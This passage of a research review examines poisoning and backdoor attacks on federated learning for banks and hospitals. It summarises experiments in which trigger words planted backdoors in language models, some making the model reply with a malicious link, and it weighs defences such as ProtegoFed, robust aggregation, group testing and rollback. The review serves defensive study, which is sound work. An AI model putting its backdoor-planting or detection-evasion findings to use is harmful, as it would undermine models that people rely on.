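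These results are strong, but they cover a narrow kind of attack. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours they trigger as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour would take more poison.

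The evidence is weaker for hospitals. Most of the image results that Abtahi and colleagues cite come from standard collections of everyday pictures, with only some medical images. In their summary of the evidence, they also list a federated learning result in which 250 samples at one malicious client achieved a success rate of at least 60%. They cite a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Souly and colleagues describe that work as an attack on the T5 language model in which 100 poisoned examples made the model treat chosen phrases as negative. The attack used ordinary training on one pool of data, so it can't support a claim about federated learning, where updates from separate clients are averaged.

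### Whether a fixed number is enough in a federation

There is some reason to expect the result to carry over to federated learning. Ordinary training also averages gradients across a batch of records at each step, and the attacks worked even though a poisoned document usually shares its batch with many clean ones. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of steps on batches containing poison for an attack to work. A federation can supply many such steps because each member trains on the same records round after round.

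However, each member of a federation takes many training steps alone before the coordinator averages its changes to the model with everyone else's. If only one bank in ten has the trigger in its data, averaging cuts the resulting change to a tenth, and the other nine banks then train on data that doesn't restore it.

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. *Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to follow requests. They simulated ten honest organisations that together tuned models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions. Some of the organisations' records contained a trigger, either an ordinary word such as "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "cf", paired with an answer the attacker had chosen.

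| Organisations with poisoned records | Poisoned share at each | Poisoned share overall | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | About 95% |
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 93% to nearly 100% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same, so the organisations would have had little reason for suspicion.

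Zhao and colleagues explain these results by treating the backdoor as a signal. They split the update from an affected organisation roughly into three parts,

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{backdoor}} + \varepsilon_k ,$$

where λ is the strength of the poison's contribution and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. The noise differs from one organisation to the next and partly cancels in the average, but the backdoor parts all point in much the same direction and add up. If a share ρ of equally weighted organisations is affected, the backdoor's strength in the average is about ρλ. Poison at one organisation in ten therefore gives a tenth of the signal that it would if all ten had it.

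The table doesn't fully separate the effect of concentrating the poison from the effect of using less of it, because the attack that failed had half as much poison overall as the weakest one that succeeded. But 4% concentrated in four organisations apparently did no better than 2% spread over all ten, which suggests that concentration weakens the attack. Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect in ordinary training, where an attack needed more poisoned samples if they were packed into a few batches.

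This casts doubt on an example from Abtahi and colleagues, in which one of 50 institutions has 250 poisoned samples among its 20,000. Only 1.25% of that institution's records are poisoned, and it has a fiftieth of the weight. In the experiment on question answering, poisoning 10% of the records at an institution with a tenth of the weight had almost no effect.

However, that experiment varied the percentage of poisoned records, not the number. To test the claim, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned records fixed while adding clean data and institutions. It would also help to control for repetition, because training went through each record 100 times in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues but only once in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues.

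Current evidence suggests that if a large federation takes a plain average of its members' updates, a few hundred bad records at one member probably won't plant a backdoor, but the same records spread across most members might. A federation of three or four gives much less protection because each member has a quarter or a third of the weight. All of this evidence comes from language models, and a fraud detector trained on columns of numbers may behave differently.

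### Finding bad records scattered across honest members

Bad records could reach many members at once if a fraud ring had accounts at every bank, or if the members bought data from the same supplier. Robust aggregation rules are poorly suited to this because they screen for updates that differ from the rest. In the experiment with ten organisations, Krum kept the trigger's success rate close to zero while fewer than half of them had poisoned records. Beyond that point it failed, because a typical update then carried the backdoor.

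In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the case in which every member is affected. They divided four sets of questions among 25 honest organisations and poisoned 10% of each organisation's records. For three of the sets, this meant 20 poisoned records per organisation, or 500 in total. That total is within the range Abtahi and colleagues give, but it is a tenth of a very small dataset, so it doesn't show that 500 would be enough in a large one.

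The poisoned model was supposed to answer any question containing the trigger with an invitation to click a malicious link. The table shows how often it did so for one trigger and two of the question sets.

| Defence | WebQA | FreebaseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 78% |
| Krum | 97% | 74% |
| Median | 97% | 91% |
| Trimmed mean | 97% | 91% |
| Each organisation filters its own records | 80% | 0% |
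| ProtegoFed | 0% | 0% |

Robust rules made little difference in most of the tests, but they did occasionally help. On another set of questions, where the trigger was a biblical writing style instead of a particular word, the median and trimmed mean cut the attack's success rate from 99% to under 10%.

Filtering records before training worked better, but results were mixed when each organisation did it alone. The GraCeFul filter found all the poisoned records in FreebaseQA but only about two thirds of those in WebQA. It groups records by how they would change the model, and the groups are often unclear when there are only a few hundred records.

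ProtegoFed improves the sorting by letting the organisations share a summary of what normal records look like.

1. Each organisation calculates how training on each record would change one small part of the model.
2. It converts these changes into frequencies, much as image compression does. Backdoors that always lead to the same answer tend to stand out at low frequencies.
3. It groups similar records and sends the coordinator the centre of the largest group.
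4. The coordinator groups the centres it receives and sends back the centre of the largest group.
5. Each organisation sorts its records again, with this shared centre included, and trains only on the records that fall into the same group as the centre.

In the main tests, this method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned records and stopped the trigger from working at all. It ran before training and took about 13 seconds. When none of the data was poisoned, it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also removes some clean records, which made up about a quarter of those removed in the hardest of the main tests.

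An attacker who knows about the defence can try to make the poisoned records harder to detect. When the researchers made the same trigger lead to four different answers, ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned records. But with four answers, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence.

The method looks promising for large federations that train language models, but it needs enough members for the largest group to be meaningful. The three US weapons laboratories would have only three centres to compare. The method also fails if most records at most members are poisoned in the same way, though few real attackers could manage that. The coordinator has to see each member's centre separately, which ordinary secure aggregation would prevent. When the researchers tested differences between organisations, they mainly varied how much poison each one had, so we don't know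 whether the filter would wrongly flag records from a children's hospital's unusual patients.

### Fake patients and estimated detection times

Abtahi and colleagues also describe eight ways someone might poison medical AI. In one, a hospital insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a million-image archive so that a model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. In another, an attacker takes over one institution in a federation of 20 to 50 and uses model poisoning to make the shared model misclassify rare cancers.

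In the most unusual scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to pose as patients, visiting clinics over 12 to 18 months and describing scripted symptoms. They might report unusual heart symptoms, say that it is probably just stress, and mention that the trouble started after a change of diet. AI software that writes up the consultations records all this, and the health system later trains its diagnostic models on the notes. At $100 to $400 per person, the recruits would cost between $20,000 and $200,000.

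As in the fraud ring's scheme, the labels could be correct. If the recruits are healthy, their heart tests will find nothing wrong and their records will accurately say so, so a doctor who checked the labels would find no mistakes. But hundreds of people would have to keep the secret for over a year, and the attack would work only if the model learned from the script and not from the test results. The researchers give this scenario their lowest confidence rating and say it has no precedent.

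None of the eight scenarios is a real incident, as the researchers state, and they attacked no working medical system. Their estimates of how long poisoning would go unnoticed, often 6 to 12 months and over a year in a federation, are expert judgement, not measurements like Mandiant's figures for how long intruders stay in a network. The estimates are still useful for planning, since a hospital can ask whether it would notice any sooner.

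### What an institution can check in its own data

Unlike a phone maker, a bank holds the records it trains on and can examine them before training. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention two such checks, removing contributions far larger than average and removing records with false labels. A bank could do much more, although attackers can get around every check.

| Check before training | What it could catch | How an attacker might avoid it |
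|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of records from each customer | One account with thousands of payments | Use more accounts |
| Have a second person review some of the labels | False labels from careless or dishonest staff | Supply records whose labels are correct |
| Look for accounts that share a device, an address or the same money | A ring that pays itself | Recruit people with no visible connection |
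| Leave out payments from new accounts for some months | A quick campaign | Wait |
| Record who entered or changed each label | An analyst who alters many labels | Alter a few at a time |
| Train with and without a suspicious group and compare | A group of records that changes the model's answers | Avoid forming an obvious group |

A limit on records per customer is easy to apply and effective against crude attacks. In the example with 1,000 users at each institution, a malicious user with 100 times the average number of records supplies 9% of the data. If the institution allows only ten times the average, that share falls to 1%. Banks have to set the limit carefully, because a busy shop legitimately has far more payments than a pensioner.

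A random review of records can miss a poisoning attack even when it includes poisoned records. Suppose 250 of a bank's million records are poisoned and staff review 10,000 at random. They will probably see two or three of the poisoned ones. If 1% of all labels are wrong through ordinary mistakes, they will also see about 100 of those, and nothing would mark the two or three poisoned records as an attack. The bank would do better to search for groups, such as payments that share an unusual reference and are all labelled legitimate despite looking risky. That search can find the fraud ring's payments even though their labels are correct.

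Banks are better placed than hospitals to detect poisoned records because they already have to monitor accounts for money laundering. A ring that sends the same money round dozens of new accounts is the sort of thing they look for. Searching hospital records for suspicious patients is more sensitive. Abtahi and colleagues say that health-privacy law in the United States and data-protection law in the EU both allow some analysis for security, but that most institutions avoid large-scale searches across identifiable patients because they worry about breaking the rules. They think hospitals can overcome this practical obstacle by setting up formal procedures.

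An institution can also test the finished model. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing several models from different suppliers or dates and having staff investigate when the models start to give different results for a particular group of patients. Radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, so staff would have to look for changes in the pattern of disagreement rather than single cases. Nobody has yet tried this in a clinic, and it would miss a trigger that appears in none of the test cases.

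A ring with only a few accounts at each of thirteen banks may look unremarkable to all of them. Sharing summaries like those ProtegoFed uses might help, as might agreeing to tell one another about suspicious groups of accounts. Banks can't inspect one another's payments and depend on one another's checks, so they should agree on a minimum set of checks before they start training.

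## Choosing which poisoning attacks to study and defend against

The members of a federation have to decide which attackers they want to defend against before they can agree on checks. Researchers designing experiments face the same decision, and they disagree about it. Some want to study only attacks that somebody could carry out today, while others want defences that would withstand the worst attacker they can imagine.

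### Likely attacks or the worst case

The main reason to concentrate on practical attacks is that defences have drawbacks. A federation of eight banks that adopts Krum discards seven of its eight updates in every round, which is a lot to give up for protection against an intrusion that may never happen. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the conclusions of worst-case analysis don't apply to systems in use, though they accept that it is interesting in theory. The people who build those systems seem to agree, since only three of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators listed in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offer a robust aggregation rule.

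Chen and colleagues also show how much tests can exaggerate the threat from an attack. Many experiments put a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, although a real coordinator picks phones at random. If it picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have at least four chosen in nearly every round. When the researchers chose clients at random and made only 1% to 10% of them malicious, several attacks became erratic or clearly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

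That is good evidence about phones but weak evidence about banks, because a bank takes part in every round. In the same example, the chance that the coordinator picks a particular client five rounds in a row is 1 in 100,000. An experiment with the same attacker in every round therefore models a breached bank correctly but is unrealistic for phones.

Supporters of worst-case guarantees can reply that nobody knows how likely most attacks are, since even the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose are expert estimates. An attacker who learns that a federation has prepared only for likely attacks can also choose an unlikely one. A guarantee that covers any update a bank could send still holds when somebody invents a new attack.

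Guarantees have weaknesses, though. In theory, the trimmed mean withstands up to 25% compromised clients. But when Shejwalkar and colleagues compromised 10% of the clients training a handwriting model, the attacks did more damage under the trimmed mean than under norm bounding, which has no established guarantee. Most guarantees also assume an honest coordinator.

Papers that assume many attackers don't always test skilled ones. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% relied on simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. They recommend attacks designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. In their own experiments they made 20% of clients malicious to keep their results comparable with earlier work, which is a fair reason to use that percentage but doesn't make it realistic. Two of the five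 authors had also written *Back to the Drawing Board*, which calls such percentages impractical.

A federation can combine the two approaches. It should use plausibility to judge how an attacker gets in and how many members they reach, because these depend on security, suppliers and contracts, which it can examine. It should assume the worst about what the attacker does next, because that depends on skill, which it can't observe. Shejwalkar and colleagues already do some of this by assuming that the attacker knows the limit used in norm bounding. A federation of eight banks should therefore plan for one breach by an expert who knows the aggregation rule before it plans for four breaches by amateurs.

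### Attackers who never communicate

*XFED* argues that collusion between hacked institutions is unrealistic because an attacker would have to breach several well-monitored networks and coordination between them would be easy to detect. It instead studies compromised clients that pursue the same aim without communicating.

Each attacking client computes its honest update and adds a change in the opposite direction. It measures how far the shared model moved in earlier rounds to choose a change that is large but not suspicious, because honest updates tend to be about as large as those movements. One hacked bank could do this alone, since it receives every version of the model.

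In a simulated federation of 40 institutions, 8 of them malicious, the attack lowered accuracy on pictures of clothing by 55 percentage points under the plain average, 19 under the trimmed mean and 10 under Multi-Krum. It lowered accuracy by only 2 points under FLTrust, a defence in which the coordinator trains on a small trusted dataset and gives less weight to updates that point in a different direction from its own. *XFED* objects that storing data on the server goes against a principle of federated learning. That objection matters less among institutions, because the coordinator is often a member with its own data. But the trusted data has to be representative. In a test on shopping records, accuracy fell from 74% to 62% as the trusted set became more lopsided.

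Hacked institutions are harder to detect if they don't communicate with each other, but someone still has to hack eight of them, which *XFED* describes as extremely difficult. A compromised software update could infect many institutions at once, and each copy could then act alone. But the attacker could also write a joint plan into the software beforehand, and might reach all 40 members instead of eight.

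The results for fewer attackers are more relevant to institutions. With 5% of clients malicious, the same share as one member in a federation of 20, the attack already defeated five of the defences on handwritten digits. *XFED* also disputes Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that a plain average is enough to protect real systems. Its experiments support that objection for institutions but don't test the tiny shares of compromised phones on which the conclusion was based.

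### Whether federations of banks invite poisoning

In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) see far more danger in banks. They argue that federated learning inherently encourages model poisoning because the coordinator isn't allowed to inspect the data behind an update. In their example, a compromised bank in a network sends updates that make the shared model miss certain kinds of transaction, creating a "safe passage" for money laundering. They rank backdoors as the most serious form of model poisoning because the model stays accurate on ordinary data and the backdoor can remain after the attacker has left.

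That ranking makes sense for a fraud detector, and it draws attention to the attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues left out. The argument about incentives is less convincing. Hidden data gives a bank an opportunity to cheat, but the bank still needs a motive, and most banks would risk more than they could gain. The laundering example begins with a member that is already compromised, so it doesn't address how hard it is to compromise one.

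Much of the evidence comes from experiments on everyday images. Zeng and colleagues apply the fake-client attack from *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* to finance, but this attack is harder to use against institutions that verify their members. In their best evidence, a participant that couldn't see the labels planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time on two credit datasets. But that experiment divided the data by feature rather than by record, so it provides little evidence about eight banks that average their updates.

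### How two real projects describe their attackers

People who build a federation have to choose a description of the attacker. HL7 Europe's requirements for FLUTE, the prostate cancer federation, include three.

- Every party follows the rules, though some may try to learn what they can from the messages.
- At least a fraction *t* of the parties is honest, and the rest may collude.
- Honest parties hold at least a fraction *t* of the data.

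With eight banks, one coordinator and *t* set at 80%, the second assumption allows one dishonest party. The third counts data instead, so a single dishonest bank with 30% of the records would violate it, but three dishonest banks with 5% each would not. Counting by data suits a federation that weights banks by size, while counting by party suits one that weights them equally.

FLUTE also considers parties that most experiments omit. A *data hub* pools records from several hospitals and takes part as one member, so a hospital that supplies the hub could collude with others to bias the results. The manufacturer of the secure hardware might also be malicious. One suggested remedy is to combine processors from several manufacturers, so the protection fails only if all of them are malicious.

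The Singapore government's *Privacy and Security Controls* guidance matches each risk with countermeasures. For malicious or poor-quality updates, it recommends monitoring their statistics, considering a robust aggregation rule and setting rules for participation. For unauthorised participants, it recommends giving each client a separate certificate that can be revoked. Its list of risks includes a coordinator that tries to read the updates, but not one that alters the shared model.

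An engineer can act on this list more easily than on an assumed fraction of honest parties, but a researcher using it to test a defence must first decide how many members are malicious, which the guidance doesn't specify. A federation would benefit from specifying both how many attackers it intends to withstand and a control for each way they might get in.

### What eight banks can do about a breach

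Suppose eight banks train a shared fraud model in 100 rounds over 150 days, with each bank's updates given equal weight. A software company supplies the program that each bank runs, and a jointly owned company runs the coordinator. After round 95, the police tell Bank F that intruders have been in its network. Because the banks are few and know one another, they can respond in ways that a service training a model on consumers' phones can't.

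1. **They cut off Bank F.** The coordinator revokes the bank's certificate and rejects anything sent with it.
2. **They date the break-in.** The Singapore guidance recommends logging at least who took part, when each round began and ended, the settings, and where the saved models are. By comparing these logs with Bank F's own security records, the banks find that the intruders reached the training system in round 60.
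3. **They roll back.** The banks restore the model from round 59 and lose 36 rounds of work. If Bank F's logs had gone back only 30 days, or 20 rounds, they might have had to start again.
4. **They retrain without Bank F** until it has cleaned its systems.

FedRecover could shorten the last step. Khan and colleagues explain that the coordinator keeps every update from the original training and uses them to estimate what the remaining members would send now. The coordinator requests real updates at the start, at regular intervals and at the end. If the model has 10 million parameters of four bytes each, the stored updates from 95 rounds take up about 30 gigabytes, which a bank can easily store. The method doesn't suit phones, because it needs a continuous history from each client.

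The police usually won't warn the banks, so the banks also need to test the model themselves. Each bank can set aside recent payments that it knows were fraudulent or legitimate and test every new version on them. The banks should measure the share of frauds caught rather than overall accuracy, because if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

The banks should look at test results both for each bank and for all eight combined. Results for each bank can reveal a model that fails mainly on that bank's customers, yet Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the papers they reviewed reported results for individual clients. Combined results reveal smaller changes because they include more frauds. If a bank tests a model on 200 frauds and the model normally catches 80% of them, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 3 percentage points.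 With 1,600 frauds across all eight banks, it moves by about 1 point. Neither set of results will reveal a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the test payments.

To find out which bank caused a drop, the coordinator can average the round's updates eight more times, leaving out a different bank each time, and ask the banks to test the results. If the model is better without Bank F's update, that is a reason to investigate Bank F. This is much quicker than retraining the model without each bank in turn, but it measures only the damage done in that round.

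### Which controls conflict with secure aggregation

Kairouz and colleagues warn in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that protecting privacy can make attacks harder to detect and correct. This conflict affects only some of the controls.

| Control | Can the banks use it with ordinary secure aggregation? |
|---|---|
| Certificates and revocation | Yes |
| Logs and saved copies of the shared model | Yes |
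| Testing the shared model on each bank's own payments | Yes |
| Excluding a bank and rolling back | Yes |
| Monitoring each bank's updates for unusual values | No, because the coordinator sees only the total |
| Averaging a round again without one bank | No, because the coordinator would need that bank's update |
| Retraining without one bank | Yes, but comparing the totals may reveal that bank's update |
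| FedRecover | No, because it needs every bank's past updates |

With secure aggregation, the banks can tell that something has gone wrong and return to an earlier model, but they can't easily tell who was responsible.

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, propose a compromise based on group testing, a method for finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The coordinator sees the total for each of several overlapping groups and tests each group's model on a small dataset of its own. Eight banks could use these six groups:

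| | One half | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First split | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H |
| Second split | A, B, E, F | C, D, G, H |
| Third split | A, C, E, G | B, D, F, H |

If Bank F sends a damaging update, the groups EFGH, ABEF and BDFH do badly, and F is the only bank in all three. Even by adding and subtracting the group totals, the coordinator can't isolate one bank's update or any combination of two or three banks' updates, so each bank has the privacy it would get from secure aggregation among four banks instead of eight.

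This design can identify only one malicious bank. If Banks A and H were both malicious, all six groups would contain at least one of them, and the method would flag every bank. It could also miss a backdoor, because the groups' models would do well on payments without the trigger. Xhemrishi and colleagues tested their method on 15 simulated institutions and found that it greatly reduced the success of an attack with false labels. They did not study model poisoning because they consider data poisoning the most realistic attack on institutions, so we don't know how well the method would work against a skilled intruder.

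### Six routes to the eight banks' model

The table sets out how each kind of attacker could poison the banks' model.

| Route | Access needed | Banks affected | Likely goal | Main deterrent | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | One bank's training system or credentials | One | Get stolen money past the other banks; for a hostile state, sabotage | Easier ways to make money; prosecution, if the police can reach them | A signed record of each training step, with rollback |
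| Software supplier | The power to alter a release | Up to eight | A backdoor or sabotage | For the supplier, ruin; for someone who hacks it, very little | Independent builds, and installing releases at a few banks first |
| Coordinator | The server | All eight, through the shared model | Anything | For the company, its contract; for a hacker, very little | Banks recompute the average and compare their copies of the model |
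| Dishonest bank | None beyond what it has | One | Get the model for free or weaken rivals | Damages and expulsion | Comparisons with and without the bank |
| Insider | A job that involves the training code or labels | One | Help a fraud ring, or settle a grudge | Dismissal and prosecution | A second person approves every change |
| Customers | Bank accounts | One to eight, with a few bad records at each | Make one kind of payment look safe | Closed accounts and prosecution | Limits on each customer's records, and searches for linked accounts |

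An intruder, a dishonest bank and an employee who maintains the training code can each control one bank's updates completely, so researchers can study all three routes with one experiment in which one bank out of eight sends arbitrary updates. The attacker in the experiment should usually try to plant a backdoor, because that is what a fraud ring would pay for. The case of a single malicious or compromised bank deserves more attention than it gets, since much of the research assumes that more institutions are compromised, and Shejwalkar and colleagues ruled out the compromise of even one.

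Customers are probably the most common attackers, because they don't have to break into anything. To study them, researchers should keep all eight banks honest and scatter bad records across the banks' data. Record filters are a better defence to test here than robust aggregation rules, which did little against poison spread across every member in most of the experiments described earlier.

Attacks through the supplier or the coordinator would do the most damage, but testing aggregation rules against them is largely pointless because the attacker can bypass the rule. Researchers would learn more by testing whether the banks' audits would catch an altered release or a false average, and how quickly.

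For a federation of eight banks, a reasonable stress test is to assume that two are compromised. One attacker could reach both through a company that manages their computers, and Krum's guarantee covers two attackers among eight members. A coordinated attack through four separately hacked banks should be a low priority.

### What an experiment should report

A result such as "the attack succeeded with 20% of clients compromised" is hard to apply to a group of eight banks, because 20% of eight is 1.6. Readers need enough detail to tell which attack route an experiment represents.

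| What to report | Example for the eight banks |
|---|---|
| Number of members, and how many are compromised | One of eight |
| Which member, and its weight | The largest bank, with 30% of the records; repeated for the smallest |
| What the attacker controls and sees | The training system and the shared model, but not other banks' updates |
| When the attack starts and how long it lasts | Rounds 92 to 100 |
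| Goal | Transfers of 900 to 950 euros to new accounts pass at the other seven banks |
| Defence, and whether the attacker knows it | Norm bounding with secure aggregation; the attacker knows the limit |
| Result | Frauds caught at each bank, and how often the backdoor works, in the model the banks release |

If weights depend on size, it matters which bank is compromised. In the hospital experiments by Raggio and colleagues, poisoning the largest member did several times as much damage as poisoning one of the smallest. With only eight banks, researchers can run the experiment once with each bank compromised and publish all eight results.

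Researchers can base the length of a simulated attack on real intrusions. Mandiant's overall median of 14 days would cover about 9 of the banks' 100 rounds, and its median of 122 days for espionage would cover about 81. Experiments should also vary when the attack starts, because later honest training may undo an early attack.

Chen and colleagues recommend averaging an attack's success over the last 10% of rounds and reporting how much it varies, because the result from the final round alone may be a fluke. This is good advice for unstable attacks, but the average could hide a well-timed one. If an intruder waits until the last of 100 rounds to plant a backdoor that always works, the average over the last ten rounds is only 10%, even though the banks release a fully compromised model. Researchers should therefore report the attack's success on the released model separately.

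They should also run the defence with no attacker and report the results for each bank, because a robust rule may disadvantage an honest but unusual member, like the children's hospital in the example.
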